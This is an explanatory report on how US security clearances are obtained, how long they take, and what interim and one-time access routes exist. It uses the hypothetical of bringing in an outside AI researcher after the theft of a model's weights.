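# Security clearance and vetting delays as a limit on emergency staffing for AI crises

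## What is a security clearance, and how does a person get one?

A security clearance is a government's formal decision that it can trust a person with classified information up to a given level, such as Secret or Top Secret. In the United States, the decision follows a background investigation, and the process usually takes months. In an AI emergency, the government could need people much sooner. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, found in *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) that most of the relevant experts work at companies, universities and non-profit organisations. The government would have to vet them before showing them classified information.

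Suppose thieves have copied the weights of a leading AI model, the numbers that make up the trained system. A federal agency is trying to work out what the thieves could do with the model, and some of the evidence is classified. The agency wants help from a university researcher who has spent years studying how such models work internally. She is a US citizen and has never held a clearance. The agency would like her to start next week and stay for about two months.

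### Sponsorship

She cannot start the process herself. She needs a sponsor, either the agency or an employer that already has government approval for classified work. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a 2026 guide by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, divides vetting into six steps. The first is a conditional job offer, together with sponsorship for a clearance if the job calls for one. She does not have to become a career civil servant. *Executive Order 12968* (Federal Register, 1995), the presidential order on access to classified information, defines an agency's employees to include its experts, consultants, contractors and grantees.

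If she worked for an AI company, the company might sponsor her instead, but only after the government had approved the company. Section 117.9 of the federal industrial security rule bars a contractor and its staff from seeing classified information until the government has found the contractor eligible. A company that has never done classified work would therefore need to be vetted first.

People cannot apply for their own clearance because a clearance belongs, in effect, to a job. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs most US background investigations, says in its *FAQs* on adjudication that only the employing organisation can judge whether a position needs classified access, and that people who already hold clearances cannot nominate anyone else. The researcher could not have started the paperwork early either. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the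 government's human resources agency, says in its *e-QIP* guidance that individuals "cannot pre-apply"; the online form opens only when a sponsor invites them.

This reflects a policy of keeping the cleared population small. With few exceptions, the 1995 order lets agencies request eligibility only for a "demonstrated, foreseeable need", and it prohibits requests beyond actual requirements. Section 117.10 of the industrial security rule, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), similarly bars contractors from using clearance requests to build up "a cache of cleared employees". They can request clearance for a new recruit before the first day of work, but only after both sides have committed to the job in writing, with a start date no later than 45 days after the government grants eligibility. The likely reasons for these limits are that each additional cleared person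 could leak and each investigation costs money. On a plain reading, the rules would not have allowed the researcher to be cleared before the theft just because she might be useful some day.

The order lets an agency grant eligibility for a single classified project if the agency limits access to that project and sets a date or event that ends the eligibility. The investigation must still meet the usual standards, however short the project is.

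### The questionnaire and the investigation

Once the agency invites her, the researcher fills in Standard Form 86, the Questionnaire for National Security Positions. She lists ten years of employment, leaving no gaps, the places she has lived, and the names, addresses and birth dates of relatives. She also names the foreign nationals with whom she has close or continuing contact, which may take an AI researcher some time. *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026) advises applicants to consider whether affection, influence, common interests or obligation bind them to the person, so a long-standing co-author abroad could well qualify.

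She signs releases that open her records to investigators and gives her fingerprints, which they need before the investigation can begin. The sponsor checks the form and sends it back if anything is missing. DCSA's *Investigations & Clearance Process* lists consequences for withholding or falsifying information that range from loss of eligibility to prosecution.

In April 2026, DCSA began introducing a simpler form, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, which combines three older ones. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting reform, records only a little over 300 completed questionnaires in the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year. DCSA started with people who were updating existing records, so a newcomer in late 2026 would very probably still fill out the old form.

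The sponsor then runs database checks on identity, citizenship, credit and criminal records. Some agencies grant an interim clearance or let the person begin unclassified work while the full investigation continues.

The sponsor chooses the depth of that inquiry, and DCSA usually supplies the investigators. It conducts more than 95 percent of federal background investigations, according to Walsh and colleagues. The investigators check the researcher's answers against records from police forces, courts, employers, universities and creditors. They may also interview her and her friends, colleagues, landlords and neighbours. If she has lived in several places, several investigators can work on the case at once. For a Top Secret clearance, they also run checks on a spouse or live-in partner, according to DCSA's *FAQs* for industry.

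Intelligence agencies often add further checks. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*, some agencies give applicants a polygraph test and others give a psychological or medical examination. An existing clearance from elsewhere may not speed up an application to one of these agencies.

### The decision

The investigators write up what they found, and an adjudicator, a trained government official, decides whether to grant eligibility. The adjudicator usually works for the sponsoring agency, but an office within DCSA decides cases for employees of defence contractors.

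Every agency applies the same thirteen criteria, set out in the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), or SEAD 4. Three concern loyalty: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference. Seven cover sexual behaviour, personal conduct, criminal conduct, alcohol, drugs, finances and psychological conditions. The last three cover the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology.

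Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that can allay it. Under the guideline on foreign influence, for instance, a professional associate abroad counts against the researcher if the contact creates a heightened risk of pressure or manipulation. Substantial business interests in another country also count against her. She could allay the concern by showing that her ties to the United States are so deep and long-standing that an adjudicator can expect her to put them first.

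The adjudicator weighs all this information, favourable and unfavourable, past and present, to reach an overall judgement of whether the applicant is "an acceptable security risk". Officials call this the whole-person concept. Nine factors guide how the adjudicator weighs any particular piece of conduct, including how serious and how recent it was, how old the applicant was at the time, whether she took part voluntarily, and how likely she is to do it again. Very little in a person's past is automatically disqualifying, but the rules on citizenship and current drug use are stricter.

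This leaves adjudicators a good deal of discretion, and Walsh and colleagues point out that one agency may accept a risk that another refuses. But SEAD 4 requires that "any doubt shall be resolved in favor of the national security", and a single serious concern can be enough for refusal. The government's need for the applicant is not among the thirteen guidelines or the nine factors, so being the best person in the country for the task does not ordinarily help. An agency that wants someone badly enough can use the directive's provision for exceptions, which allows it to grant eligibility to an applicant who does not meet the standards.

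### Eligibility, access and need to know

A favourable decision makes the researcher eligible for access, but she cannot read the file yet. Under the 1995 order, access, meaning permission to see particular classified information, also requires a signed secrecy agreement and a need to know. The agreement is Standard Form 312, which contractors' staff sign in front of a witness who signs on the same day. She must also attend any security briefing the agency requires before her new colleagues can show her the file.

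Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared person may see only the information a task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. Before sharing anything, the people who hold the information must check that the person is eligible and that their work calls for it, and they have a duty to challenge requests that look unfounded. For example, someone working on the theft of an AI model might read the technical evidence but never learn the name of the informant who reported the theft, however high their clearance.

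Eligibility lasts longer than access, and the government keeps checking people who are eligible. The sixth and final step in the RAND guide is enrolment in continuous vetting, a system of automated checks on things such as criminal records, foreign travel and suspicious financial activity. It replaces the full reinvestigation that cleared people used to have every five to ten years. With a few exceptions, DCSA stopped offering those reinvestigations at the end of June 2026.

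### The levels

The level of clearance depends on how much harm a leak could do. Secret and Top Secret matter most here, but the researcher might come across any of the following.

| Name | What it covers | Investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Information whose disclosure could damage national security | Lower tier |
| Secret | Information whose disclosure could do serious damage | Lower tier |
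| Top Secret | Information whose disclosure could do exceptionally grave damage | Higher tier |
| Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) | Mostly intelligence material, open only to Top Secret holders with a further approval | Higher tier |
| L | The Energy Department's counterpart to Secret | Lower tier |
| Q | The Energy Department's counterpart to Top Secret | Higher tier |

Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is divided into compartments, each with its own controls, and approval for one does not give access to the others. People often mistake SCI for a level above Top Secret because of the term "TS/SCI clearance."

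The Energy Department's letter names for clearances are a historical leftover. According to ClearanceJobs's *The FOIA Process Demystified* (2023), atomic energy law has its own category, Restricted Data, for classified information about nuclear weapons and related technology, and lawmakers never reconciled the department's terms with those used elsewhere. The department kept its letters but aligned its investigations with other agencies'. Its adjudicators now also apply SEAD 4, under a department rule that replaced its older guidelines. A Q clearance could matter in an AI emergency because the department's national laboratories are among the few places in government with their own AI expertise, and a researcher they called in might need one.

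### Suitability, and who is in charge

The government also checks separately whether the researcher should work for it at all. Officials call this check a suitability determination for most civil service posts and a fitness determination for contractors, military personnel and certain special appointments. It covers character and conduct, such as misconduct in earlier jobs, dishonesty, violence and crime. The clearance decision depends instead on whether she would protect secrets, but much of the evidence is the same, and an agency will often settle both questions together.

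Federal rules call for a suitability investigation even when a job involves no classified information. If the agency removed all classified information from the evidence on the stolen model, the researcher would not need a clearance. She would still face some vetting, though it would probably be lighter and quicker.

Several agencies share responsibility for this process. The Director of National Intelligence, currently Jay Clayton, sets the rules for clearances as Security Executive Agent. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, sets the rules for suitability. DCSA, part of the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), carries out most of the investigations for both. The sponsor requests the clearance, usually decides whether to grant it, and controls the job that justifies it. The Performance Accountability Council, which brings together the intelligence director's office, OPM, the War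 Department and the White House budget office, is supposed to keep the reforms moving across all of them.

### Why emergencies strain the system

A few months of investigation is reasonable for somebody who will handle secrets for twenty years, but it can outlast a two-month assignment. The test of a "foreseeable" need also fits a planned vacancy better than an unexpected theft. Contractors can do little to speed up an urgent case, since DCSA tells companies that it no longer accepts Critical Priority Requests, which once let them ask for faster handling of selected cases. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026), in *Insights and Tools to Improve the Applicant Experience*, found that the government designed its vetting system mainly around security concerns and has sometimes neglected the people going through it. The Institute for Law & AI describes a more basic problem, which is that days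 matter in a crisis but the hiring system typically takes months. The institute is arguing for a standing reserve of AI experts, so it has a reason to emphasize delays, but Walsh and colleagues, who have no such stake, also tell applicants that a clearance can take several months or longer.

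## How long does clearance take, and what makes the queue grow?

In mid-2026, contractors' staff waited an average of 243 days for a decision on a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a first Secret clearance. DCSA presented these figures to a committee of government and industry representatives, and ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for cleared workers, published them. Suppose the thieves in the earlier example copied the AI model on 1 December 2026, and the university researcher started work that day for a government-approved contractor. At the average pace, she would get a Secret clearance in mid-June 2027 and a Top Secret clearance on 1 August, six months after her two-month assignment should have ended.

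The 243 days consist of 20 for initiation (the paperwork before the investigation), 97 for the investigation itself and 126 for adjudication. For a Secret clearance, the stages take 21, 59 and 117 days. Adjudication takes longer than the investigation at both levels, even though the adjudicator starts with a finished file. Few files can take four months to read, so most of that time is probably spent waiting.

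### Why the published times differ

Other official figures are much lower. For April to June 2026, the third quarter of the fiscal year, the Performance Accountability Council projected an average of 146 days at the Top Secret level and 82 at the Secret level across the whole executive branch. These are also end-to-end times, measured from when an agency begins collecting information from the applicant to the date of the recorded decision, according to the Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*.

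Part of the gap comes from a change in which cases officials count. They used to report the average time for only the fastest 90 percent, an approach Congress established in 2004. In 2026 they began to count every case. DCSA's figures for contractors use the new method, but the council's end-to-end projections still use the old one.

The council's figures for DCSA show that Top Secret-level investigations from April to June 2026 averaged 67 days by the old method and 82 by the new one. This implies that the slowest tenth averaged about 217 days (0.9 × 67 + 0.1 × 217 = 82). Secret-level investigations averaged 49 and 57 days, which implies about 129 days for the slowest tenth. An AI researcher who has lived in three countries and has co-authors in several more could easily fall into that group, although the council does not break down its figures by applicants' backgrounds.

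Contractors' staff also wait longer than average. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives DCSA's contractor figures for October to December 2025, when everybody still used the old method, as 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret, against government-wide averages of 205 and 92. A government shutdown delayed new contractor cases that quarter, which may explain some of the difference. Still, an agency in a hurry might do better to hire the researcher directly than through a contractor.

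| What the figure covers | Period | Cases counted | Top Secret level (days) | Secret level (days) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors, end to end | Mid-2026 | All | 243 | 197 | ClearanceJobs |
| Contractors, end to end | Oct–Dec 2025 | Fastest 90% | 227 | 156 | ClearanceJobs |
| Whole government, end to end | Oct–Dec 2025 | Fastest 90% | 205 | 92 | Performance Accountability Council |
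| Whole government, end to end (projected) | Apr–Jun 2026 | Fastest 90% | 146 | 82 | Performance Accountability Council |
| DCSA investigations only | Apr–Jun 2026 | All | 82 | 57 | Performance Accountability Council |
| DCSA investigations only | Apr–Jun 2026 | Fastest 90% | 67 | 49 | Performance Accountability Council |

Intelligence agencies are slower again. The U.S. Intelligence Community tells job applicants to expect a process of 9 to 12 months on average.

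### How reliable are the figures?

The Performance Accountability Council sometimes revises its numbers without explanation. It reported that the time for Top Secret-level investigations had fallen to 57 days in January to March 2026, the fastest in more than a decade, but its next report gave 90 days for the same quarter, using the same method. The 57 days described the pace "by the end of the quarter", so the later figure may be an average over all three months. *DCSA Processing Times*, a job-board post by Jones, notes a similar revision to the government-wide Secret figure for late 2025, from 104 days to 92.

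The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found more serious faults. Its report *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) compared official statistics from April to June 2024 with agencies' own data. It found that 36 of the 42 timing statistics it examined were inaccurate, 14 of them by 20 percent or more.

Most of the errors came from a mistake at DCSA. Under the rules, it should have set aside the tenth of cases with the longest total times, then averaged the length of each stage across the remaining cases. Instead, it removed the slowest tenth separately for each stage. A case with a quick investigation and a very slow adjudication could therefore count towards the investigation average but not the adjudication average. This made every stage look faster than it was. At the General Services Administration, for example, initiation appeared to take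 28 days when the correct figure was 36. The Defense Department got credit for meeting a goal on contractors that it had missed.

GAO did not choose a representative sample of agencies, so 86 percent is not an error rate for the whole government. But DCSA's mistake affected the timing figures for 95 percent of clearances and lasted from 2020 to 2024. DCSA says it corrected the method for data from October 2024 onwards, so the figures for 2026 should be free of that error. However, GAO found that the intelligence director's office still had no proper process for checking the data agencies sent it.

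The auditors also found that the official count of clearance time started too late, when an applicant submitted the questionnaire. This left out the 3 to 10 days people typically spend filling it in and another 2 to 5 if they have to correct it. Officials planned to start counting this time in fiscal 2026. It is unclear whether the 20 days of initiation in DCSA's latest contractor figures include it.

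Most of these problems made the process look quicker than it was. They make comparisons between quarters less reliable, but they are not evidence that a typical newcomer gets a Top Secret clearance within two months.

### How the backlog grew and shrank

Waits used to be even longer. By March 2017, a Top Secret clearance took more than 450 days, over half a year longer than in April 2016, according to Security Magazine's *Background Check Backlog Leads to Challenges for Government Job-Seekers* (2017). The magazine said waits began to lengthen after Edward Snowden, an intelligence contractor, leaked secret documents to journalists in 2013. The backlog peaked at 725,000 cases in April 2018, according to *An Update on DoD's Struggling Background Check System* (2026), Justin Overbaugh's testimony to Congress as acting director of DCSA.

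By then the government was already rebuilding the system because of a data theft. In 2015, intruders broke into computers at OPM, which ran most background investigations at the time, and compromised the vetting files of more than 22 million people. The following year the President made the Defense Department responsible for vetting technology, and the department began work on a replacement called National Background Investigation Services (NBIS). DCSA took over the investigations in 2019. The breach probably affects today's queue mainly through the long and troubled effort to build NBIS.

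Clearance times fell at first after the move. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reported that most Top Secret cases took an average of 135 days in the third quarter of 2020, down from 305 in 2019. The improvement did not last. Overbaugh put the backlog at just over 290,000 cases in September 2024. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), GAO's testimony at the same hearing, reports that by early 2025 the government was taking 206 days to complete the fastest 90 percent of initial Top Secret clearances, against a goal of 114.

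The backlog then fell to about 100,000 cases in January 2026, which Overbaugh called an all-time low. The Performance Accountability Council credits DCSA's efforts to work more efficiently. It also persuaded agencies to stop ordering most of the periodic reinvestigations that continuous vetting had made unnecessary. The federal workforce also shrank in 2025, and fewer recruits would have meant fewer new cases.

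By the end of June 2026, the backlog was back up to 121,000. The council reported a surge of requests from the military and other agencies, some for seasonal hiring and others for posts that now needed a higher level of vetting. Inquiries into continuous-vetting alerts tripled to 27,000 in one quarter. Contractors also requested more new clearances.

Even the size of the backlog is uncertain. The council's main report gives 121,000 cases, but its supplement for the same quarter gives more than 152,000, and neither document explains the difference.

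### The delayed computer system

NBIS was supposed to be ready in 2019. DCSA later promised the first full set of functions by the end of fiscal 2023, missed that date too, and paused development in early 2024 to make a new plan. By then the Defense Department had spent about $1.1 billion on NBIS and another $1.3 billion on keeping the old systems running. Czyz told Congress that the programme would need a further $2.2 billion through fiscal 2031.

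The delay matters because the council expects NBIS to decide simple cases automatically, which would free adjudicators for harder ones. In the meantime, a fault in an older system can hold up cases that are otherwise ready, as happened in early 2024, when a technical problem in the adjudication records system delayed some decisions. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Security Clearance* (2024) reported that unaffected cases averaged 20 days in adjudication, about a sixth of the Top Secret average for contractors two years later.

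DCSA now aims to finish development by the end of fiscal 2027 and switch off the old systems in 2028. GAO is sceptical. Its analysts found that the programme had never identified which tasks would delay the whole project if they ran late, and that officials had postponed at least 46 percent of the related milestones since April 2025. Overbaugh blamed the previous leadership for leaving the agency in "an identity crisis". He had reason to be hard on the leaders he replaced, but GAO had been reporting missed deadlines for years.

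### What happened during the 2025 shutdown

Clearances can also stop for reasons unrelated to vetting. Much of the government closed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 because Congress had not agreed on funding. DCSA kept investigating contractors' staff whose cases were already open. But the office that handles new contractor requests could not send those requests to investigators, according to DCSA's *Some industry personnel and security clearances to resume* (2025). Forms that companies submitted were held for later. DCSA also warned of delays to interim clearances.

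DCSA resumed processing some new requests on 3 November, but only for people supporting work that could legally continue during the shutdown. DCSA's *NISP Notification* required a government official to confirm the need for each person by name and social security number. Other DCSA work continued because it draws on a fund that does not depend on the annual budget.

If the theft had happened in those first weeks of October, a contractor could have found the ideal expert and submitted perfect paperwork the same day, and nobody would have started investigating her for a month. The November arrangement shows that officials can create a route for named individuals when they have to, but creating it took them almost five weeks.

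### How the size of the queue affects the wait

A simple formula from the study of queues, known as Little's law, helps to separate the effect of the backlog from the length of the process itself:

average wait = cases pending ÷ cases finished per day

If a clinic has 40 patients and finishes with 10 an hour, a patient can expect to be there for about four hours. This estimate, the number of patients divided by the number finished per hour, works best when patients arrive about as fast as they leave.

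In fiscal 2025, DCSA carried out 426,400 Secret-level investigations, 142,800 at the Top Secret level, 423,300 for suitability and 7,600 focused inquiries into particular issues. That comes to about 1,000,100 for the year, or 2,740 a day. With 121,000 cases pending, the average wait would be:

121,000 ÷ 2,740 ≈ 44 days

If the supplement's figure of 152,000 cases is right, the wait is about 55 days. At the same pace, the 290,000 cases of September 2024 would have meant a wait of about 106 days. The 20,000 cases added in the spring of 2026 lengthened the wait by roughly a week.

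The 44-day figure is well below the official averages of 57 days for Secret-level investigations and 82 days for Top Secret-level ones, partly because the formula combines every kind of case. Suitability investigations make up more than two-fifths of the total, and many of them are fairly light. A Top Secret investigation goes deeper and takes longer than the average case.

Official averages also lag behind the queue, since they include only cases that DCSA has finished. When investigators clear a backlog, they close many old cases, which can raise the average even as the queue shrinks. This seems to have happened in the summer of 2025. Between the third and fourth quarters of that fiscal year, pending cases fell from 203,000 to 162,000, while the government-wide time for Top Secret rose from 201 days to 220. The council warned at the time that old cases were pulling up the average. Similarly,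 a recent increase in the queue may not show up in the averages for months, so the good investigation times of spring 2026 may not last.

The formula also covers only the investigation, and for contractors the longer delay now comes afterward, in adjudication. In July to September 2025, the government-wide Top Secret average of 220 days included 168 for investigation and only 40 for adjudication. In the contractor figures for mid-2026, adjudication accounts for more than half the total. The two sets of figures cover different people and use different counting methods, so comparing them does not prove that the delay has moved from one stage to the other. Such a shift is plausible, though, because investigators who rapidly clear a backlog send many finished files to the adjudicators at once, and the adjudicators then need time to catch up. Overbaugh did not tell Congress how many cases were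 awaiting adjudication.

### Would a reserve of AI experts overload the system?

Clearing 500 AI experts as reservists at the Top Secret level would add about 0.35 percent to the 142,800 investigations that DCSA carried out at that level in fiscal 2025. At that rate, DCSA completes 500 in less than a day and a half. By Little's law, the extra cases would lengthen the average wait by about four hours.

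A reserve of 500 people would hardly affect the queue as a whole, but it might add more load at particular stages. ClearanceJobs reports backlogs for polygraph tests, and a small team of examiners could struggle if all 500 needed one. Experts with many foreign contacts would also take up more of investigators' time than the average applicant.

The reservists would wait for months mainly because they would be in the same queue as everyone else. Hiring more investigators just before calling up the reservists would therefore do little to shorten the wait. Moving the reservists to the front of the queue would help more, particularly at adjudication, but someone would still have to collect the records, conduct the interviews and weigh the results.

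The government's targets are too slow for many emergencies. It aims to finish Top Secret cases in 75 days and Secret cases in 40, from start to finish. If it met those targets, the researcher would get a Top Secret clearance about two weeks after her assignment ended, or a Secret clearance with about three weeks left to work. The law sets no firm limit either. Jones points out that Congress repealed a 60-day standard in 2023 without setting a new number of days.

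Clearance delays already affect the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure from attack and might have to respond to an AI emergency. In September 2026, while trying to rebuild its workforce after cuts the year before, CISA had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). DCSA finishes that many investigations of all kinds in about a tenth of a day, so CISA's recruits can hardly be overwhelming the system either. They had accepted ordinary jobs, and an expert called in during a crisis would need a decision much sooner.

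### Can AI speed up vetting?

DCSA hopes AI will shorten the process. Mark Nehmer, who leads analytics and innovation there, told a conference that AI could cut parts of vetting from "months to hours". Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* reports that he described tools that make many "little tiny decisions" and assemble the evidence for a human analyst, who makes the final judgement. He was talking about checks on companies as well as people, and he did not name the AI systems.

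The claim is plausible for some tasks. Software can quickly compare a questionnaire with court, credit and employment records, and current AI models can summarise a long file in minutes. But Nehmer offered no measured results, and speeding up one stage would leave the delays in the others. If AI eliminated a contractor's 97-day Top Secret investigation, the other stages would still take 146 days, and if it eliminated adjudication instead, 117 days would remain. To get the researcher started within two weeks, AI would have to remove almost all of both stages and some of the paperwork as well.

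Software also can't fix some of the delay. A former landlord has to answer the phone, and a foreign university may take weeks to confirm a degree. AI could help investigators chase replies or decide which interviews matter most, but somebody would have to accept the risk of skipping the other interviews.

The evidence is better for a simpler kind of automation. The government's eVetting service approves straightforward cases by applying fixed rules. The council estimates that in 2025 the service made more than 102,000 favourable decisions and saved 4.2 million days, or about 41 per case. That would be a large gain for someone seeking a Secret clearance. But the rules cover lower-tier cases with few or no concerns, so they would not help the researcher get a Top Secret clearance. Even at the Secret level, her file might go to a human adjudicator because of her foreign contacts.

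By 2028, DCSA also plans to use software to support adjudicators' decisions and to make video the normal method for interviews. Video should save investigators some travel and make distant witnesses easier to reach. In February 2026, Overbaugh still listed virtual interviews among the remaining work.

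## How much time do interim clearances and emergency waivers save?

An interim clearance can cut the wait for classified work from months to weeks, and perhaps to days for someone with a simple history. It gives a person provisional eligibility after initial checks, while the full investigation continues. The government publishes no current figures for how long an interim clearance takes. The closest measure is the time agencies need for a preliminary determination, which lets a person start work before vetting ends but gives no access to classified information. In April to June 2026, this took an average of 24 days for high-risk posts, the category that requires a Top Secret-level investigation. At that pace, the researcher called in on 1 December would start unclassified work on 25 December.

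The several shortcuts have names that are easy to confuse. "Interim clearance" is the everyday term for one form of temporary eligibility under SEAD 8, a policy the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published as *Temporary Eligibility* (2020). The policy also covers temporary access to a higher level and one-time access, which are meant for people in different situations.

| Route | Who can use it | Longest duration | Classified information it opens |
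|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary determination | New recruits | Until vetting ends | None |
| Interim clearance | Applicants for a full clearance | For contractors, one year unless the overseeing agency extends it | Most material at that level |
| Temporary access to a higher level | People who already hold a lower clearance | 180 days | Specific items above their level |
| One-time access | People with special expertise, among others | One year | Specific items for one task |

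### The checks before an interim clearance

The Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* (2022) details how the department applies SEAD 8. If one of its laboratories wants the researcher, she cannot ask for an interim clearance herself. Her future manager has to explain in writing why waiting would seriously delay an essential project and why no qualified person with a clearance is available. The head of that part of the department must approve the request. The request must accompany or follow an ordinary clearance application, so she still fills in the long questionnaire, gives her fingerprints and takes a drug test.

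A personnel security office then reads her questionnaire and any file the department already has on her. If it finds any security concern, it refuses the interim and her case continues at the normal pace. Otherwise, it verifies her citizenship. For interim Secret or L access, the only other check is an FBI search of her fingerprints. For Top Secret or Q, the office also needs a favourable FBI name check, which searches the bureau's own records, and a check of the National Crime Information Center, a police database. Nobody has to interview her neighbours or call her former employers at this stage.

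The office must also have requested the full investigation and asked for it to be expedited. The 1995 order on classified access, in the Federal Register (1995), requires agencies to expedite the investigation whenever they grant temporary eligibility. In principle, an interim should therefore also shorten the wait for the final clearance. This seems unlikely to help contractors' staff much, because they are all considered for interims, and if most of them get one, few cases will move ahead of the others.

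In one respect, an interim clearance is harder to get than a full one. An adjudicator making a final decision can weigh a worrying fact against everything in the applicant's favor. The Energy Department's reviewers can't do this for an interim, and the industrial security rule in the eCFR likewise allows one only if no adverse information calls the applicant's eligibility into question. An AI researcher with a long-standing co-author in China could be refused an interim in December and granted a full clearance the following August. Interims work best for people with uncomplicated histories and few foreign ties, and many leading AI researchers don't fit that description.

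### How long it takes, and how often it fails

Contractors' staff wait longer than average for a final clearance, but they have an advantage in getting an interim one. According to DCSA's *Interim Clearances*, the agency routinely considers everyone an approved contractor puts forward, and nobody has to claim a special need. Its adjudication office reviews the questionnaire and other records when the investigation begins.

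*Interim Clearances for Industrial Personnel Clearance Applicants*, an official web page from 2012, gave "within five days" as the usual wait for a contractor's interim clearance. If that were still true, the researcher could start on 6 December. But the page predates the worst of the backlog, and DCSA's current page gives no estimate.

The figures for preliminary determinations are recent, though they measure something else. The Performance Accountability Council reports that in one quarter these determinations took an average of 11 days for moderate-risk posts, which get a Secret-level investigation, and 24 days for high-risk posts. Over the eight quarters to June 2026, the averages ranged from 8 to 26 days for moderate-risk posts and from 17 to 28 for high-risk ones. Both peaked in October to December 2025, the quarter of the government shutdown. The council expects the averages to keep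 fluctuating as more agencies adopt the practice and report their times.

Full vetting took a projected 82 days for moderate-risk posts and 146 days for high-risk ones, so a preliminary determination lets people start work roughly 71 and 122 days sooner, respectively. The council therefore says most recruits wait much less than the end-to-end times suggest. That is fair for recruits who don't need classified information in their first months. For the researcher, it depends on how much of the evidence about the stolen model the agency can show her without a clearance.

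An interim clearance relies on similar quick checks, so 24 days may be a reasonable guess for a Top Secret interim too. It could take less time if the case is urgent and a senior official is pushing it, or more if the person's file is complicated. DCSA planned to extend its eVetting service to preliminary determinations in August 2026. According to the Performance Accountability Council, the service already gets recruits with simple cases into moderate-risk public trust posts more than 20 days sooner.

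Figures on refusals are even scarcer. Individual agencies issue interims, and nobody publishes a government-wide count. The best numbers come from testimony by Daniel Payne, then head of the Defense Security Service, which later became part of DCSA. ClearanceJobs (2018) reported that his agency had issued 80,000 interims to defence contractors' staff in a year and that 58,000 were in force. In the same year, the government denied clearances to 486 people in the defence industry, 165 of whom had held interims.

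About one person was eventually denied for every 485 interims issued (80,000 ÷ 165). If that ratio held for the 58,000 people with interims at the time, roughly 120 of them would later have been refused. The estimate is crude because most of the people denied that year had received their interims earlier. It also leaves out people who resigned or lost an interim before a final decision, and people who applied for an interim but did not get one. These figures do not show whether any of the 165 did harm.

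Payne was more worried about how long people stayed on interims. Defense Department guidance said interims should expire after six months, but people had held their current ones for six months to two years. The longer an investigation takes, the more classified material someone who eventually fails it can read. But the researcher, whose assignment lasts two months, would probably finish and leave before anyone reached a final decision about her.

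### What an interim leaves closed

Under the industrial security rule, an interim Secret clearance gives access to most Secret information, but not to NATO information, communications security material (such as codes and the equipment that uses them), or Restricted Data about nuclear weapons. Those three categories require a final Secret clearance. An interim Top Secret clearance gives access to Top Secret information and, if the holder already has a final Secret clearance, to the three categories up to the Secret level.

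An interim clearance does not automatically give access to SCI (mostly intelligence material) or special access programmes, which are projects with extra restrictions. The office that controls the information decides whether an interim clearance is enough. If the government learned of the theft by intercepting the thieves' messages, the most useful evidence would probably be SCI, and the researcher might be unable to read it even with an interim Top Secret clearance.

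Agencies differ over what people with interim clearances may do partly because they face different risks. An office that protects a foreign informant suffers if an unvetted newcomer exposes him, while the office that wants the newcomer's help suffers from delay. The rules let the first office decide. The 1995 order also limits temporary eligibility to particular categories of information that the job requires, so two people with the same interim clearance can have different access. The agency that granted an interim clearance must also tell any other agency considering the person that the eligibility is temporary, which may make the second agency more cautious.

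Interim clearance rules also differ on who decides. An older Navy rule, *Temporary Access (Interim Clearance)*, let commanding officers grant interim access and described doing so as a risk assessment. For interim Top Secret, the person needed a clean questionnaire and either an existing lower clearance or favourable record checks. A commander who is short of crew for a deployment will presumably take more risk than a central adjudication office.

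A company that needs approval for classified work can also get interim approval, but the overseeing agency has complete discretion over whether to grant it. If an AI company had never done classified work, both the company and the researcher would need interim clearances before she could open the file.

### If the full investigation goes badly

An agency can withdraw an interim clearance as soon as the investigation turns up something worrying. The holder cannot appeal, because a withdrawal is not a denial under the industrial security rule. Under the 1995 order, a person who is refused a final clearance normally gets written reasons, a chance to reply and an appeal to a panel. An interim holder has to wait for the final decision to get any of these. Under the Energy Department's rules, adjudication continues after an interim clearance is cancelled.

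If the final decision is unfavourable, the 1995 order requires the agency to end the person's access immediately, along with any assignment that depends on it. An emergency team could therefore lose its main expert in the middle of a task. If she is also one of the managers whose clearance supports her company's own interim approval, the company must remove her from that position or lose its approval too.

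She will still remember what she has read after her access ends. The secrecy agreement she signed still binds her, but it may do little to restrain her if she was dishonest to begin with. The government can reduce the possible damage only by limiting what she sees before it knows the result.

### Access for a single emergency

Two other routes do this by design. The first gives people already investigated and cleared at one level temporary access to a higher one. The 1995 order allows this for up to 180 days, for a need that officials don't expect to recur. The access covers only specific information, and the agency must keep a written record of what the person sees. If the information belongs to another agency, that agency must agree.

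The Energy Department lets a person go up one level in this way, for example from Secret to Top Secret or Q, while a fully cleared supervisor keeps custody of the material. No new investigation has to begin first, so an expert with a Secret clearance could in principle start on Top Secret evidence almost as soon as officials approved it. The researcher has never held a clearance, so cannot use this route.

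One-time access suits her better. The Energy Department allows it in exceptional circumstances for people whose expertise offers "specialized and important benefit" to the government, or who need the information for other national security reasons. The request must describe her unique qualifications, the expected benefit, and what information she will see and when. She must also be a US citizen. Non-citizens cannot get interim clearances either, no matter how much the government needs their help.

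One-time access requires lighter checks than an interim clearance. For Top Secret or Q, the department collects basic personal details, her police record, and information about her foreign contacts, relatives and travel. It also searches two clearance databases, the FBI's records, the police database and the indexes of the intelligence agencies. For Secret or L, it does not require the details of foreign contacts. She would sign the consent forms from the long questionnaire, but the rules do not require the whole form or a full investigation. The department does not publish how long one-time access takes to grant, but most of these checks are database searches that could plausibly take days.

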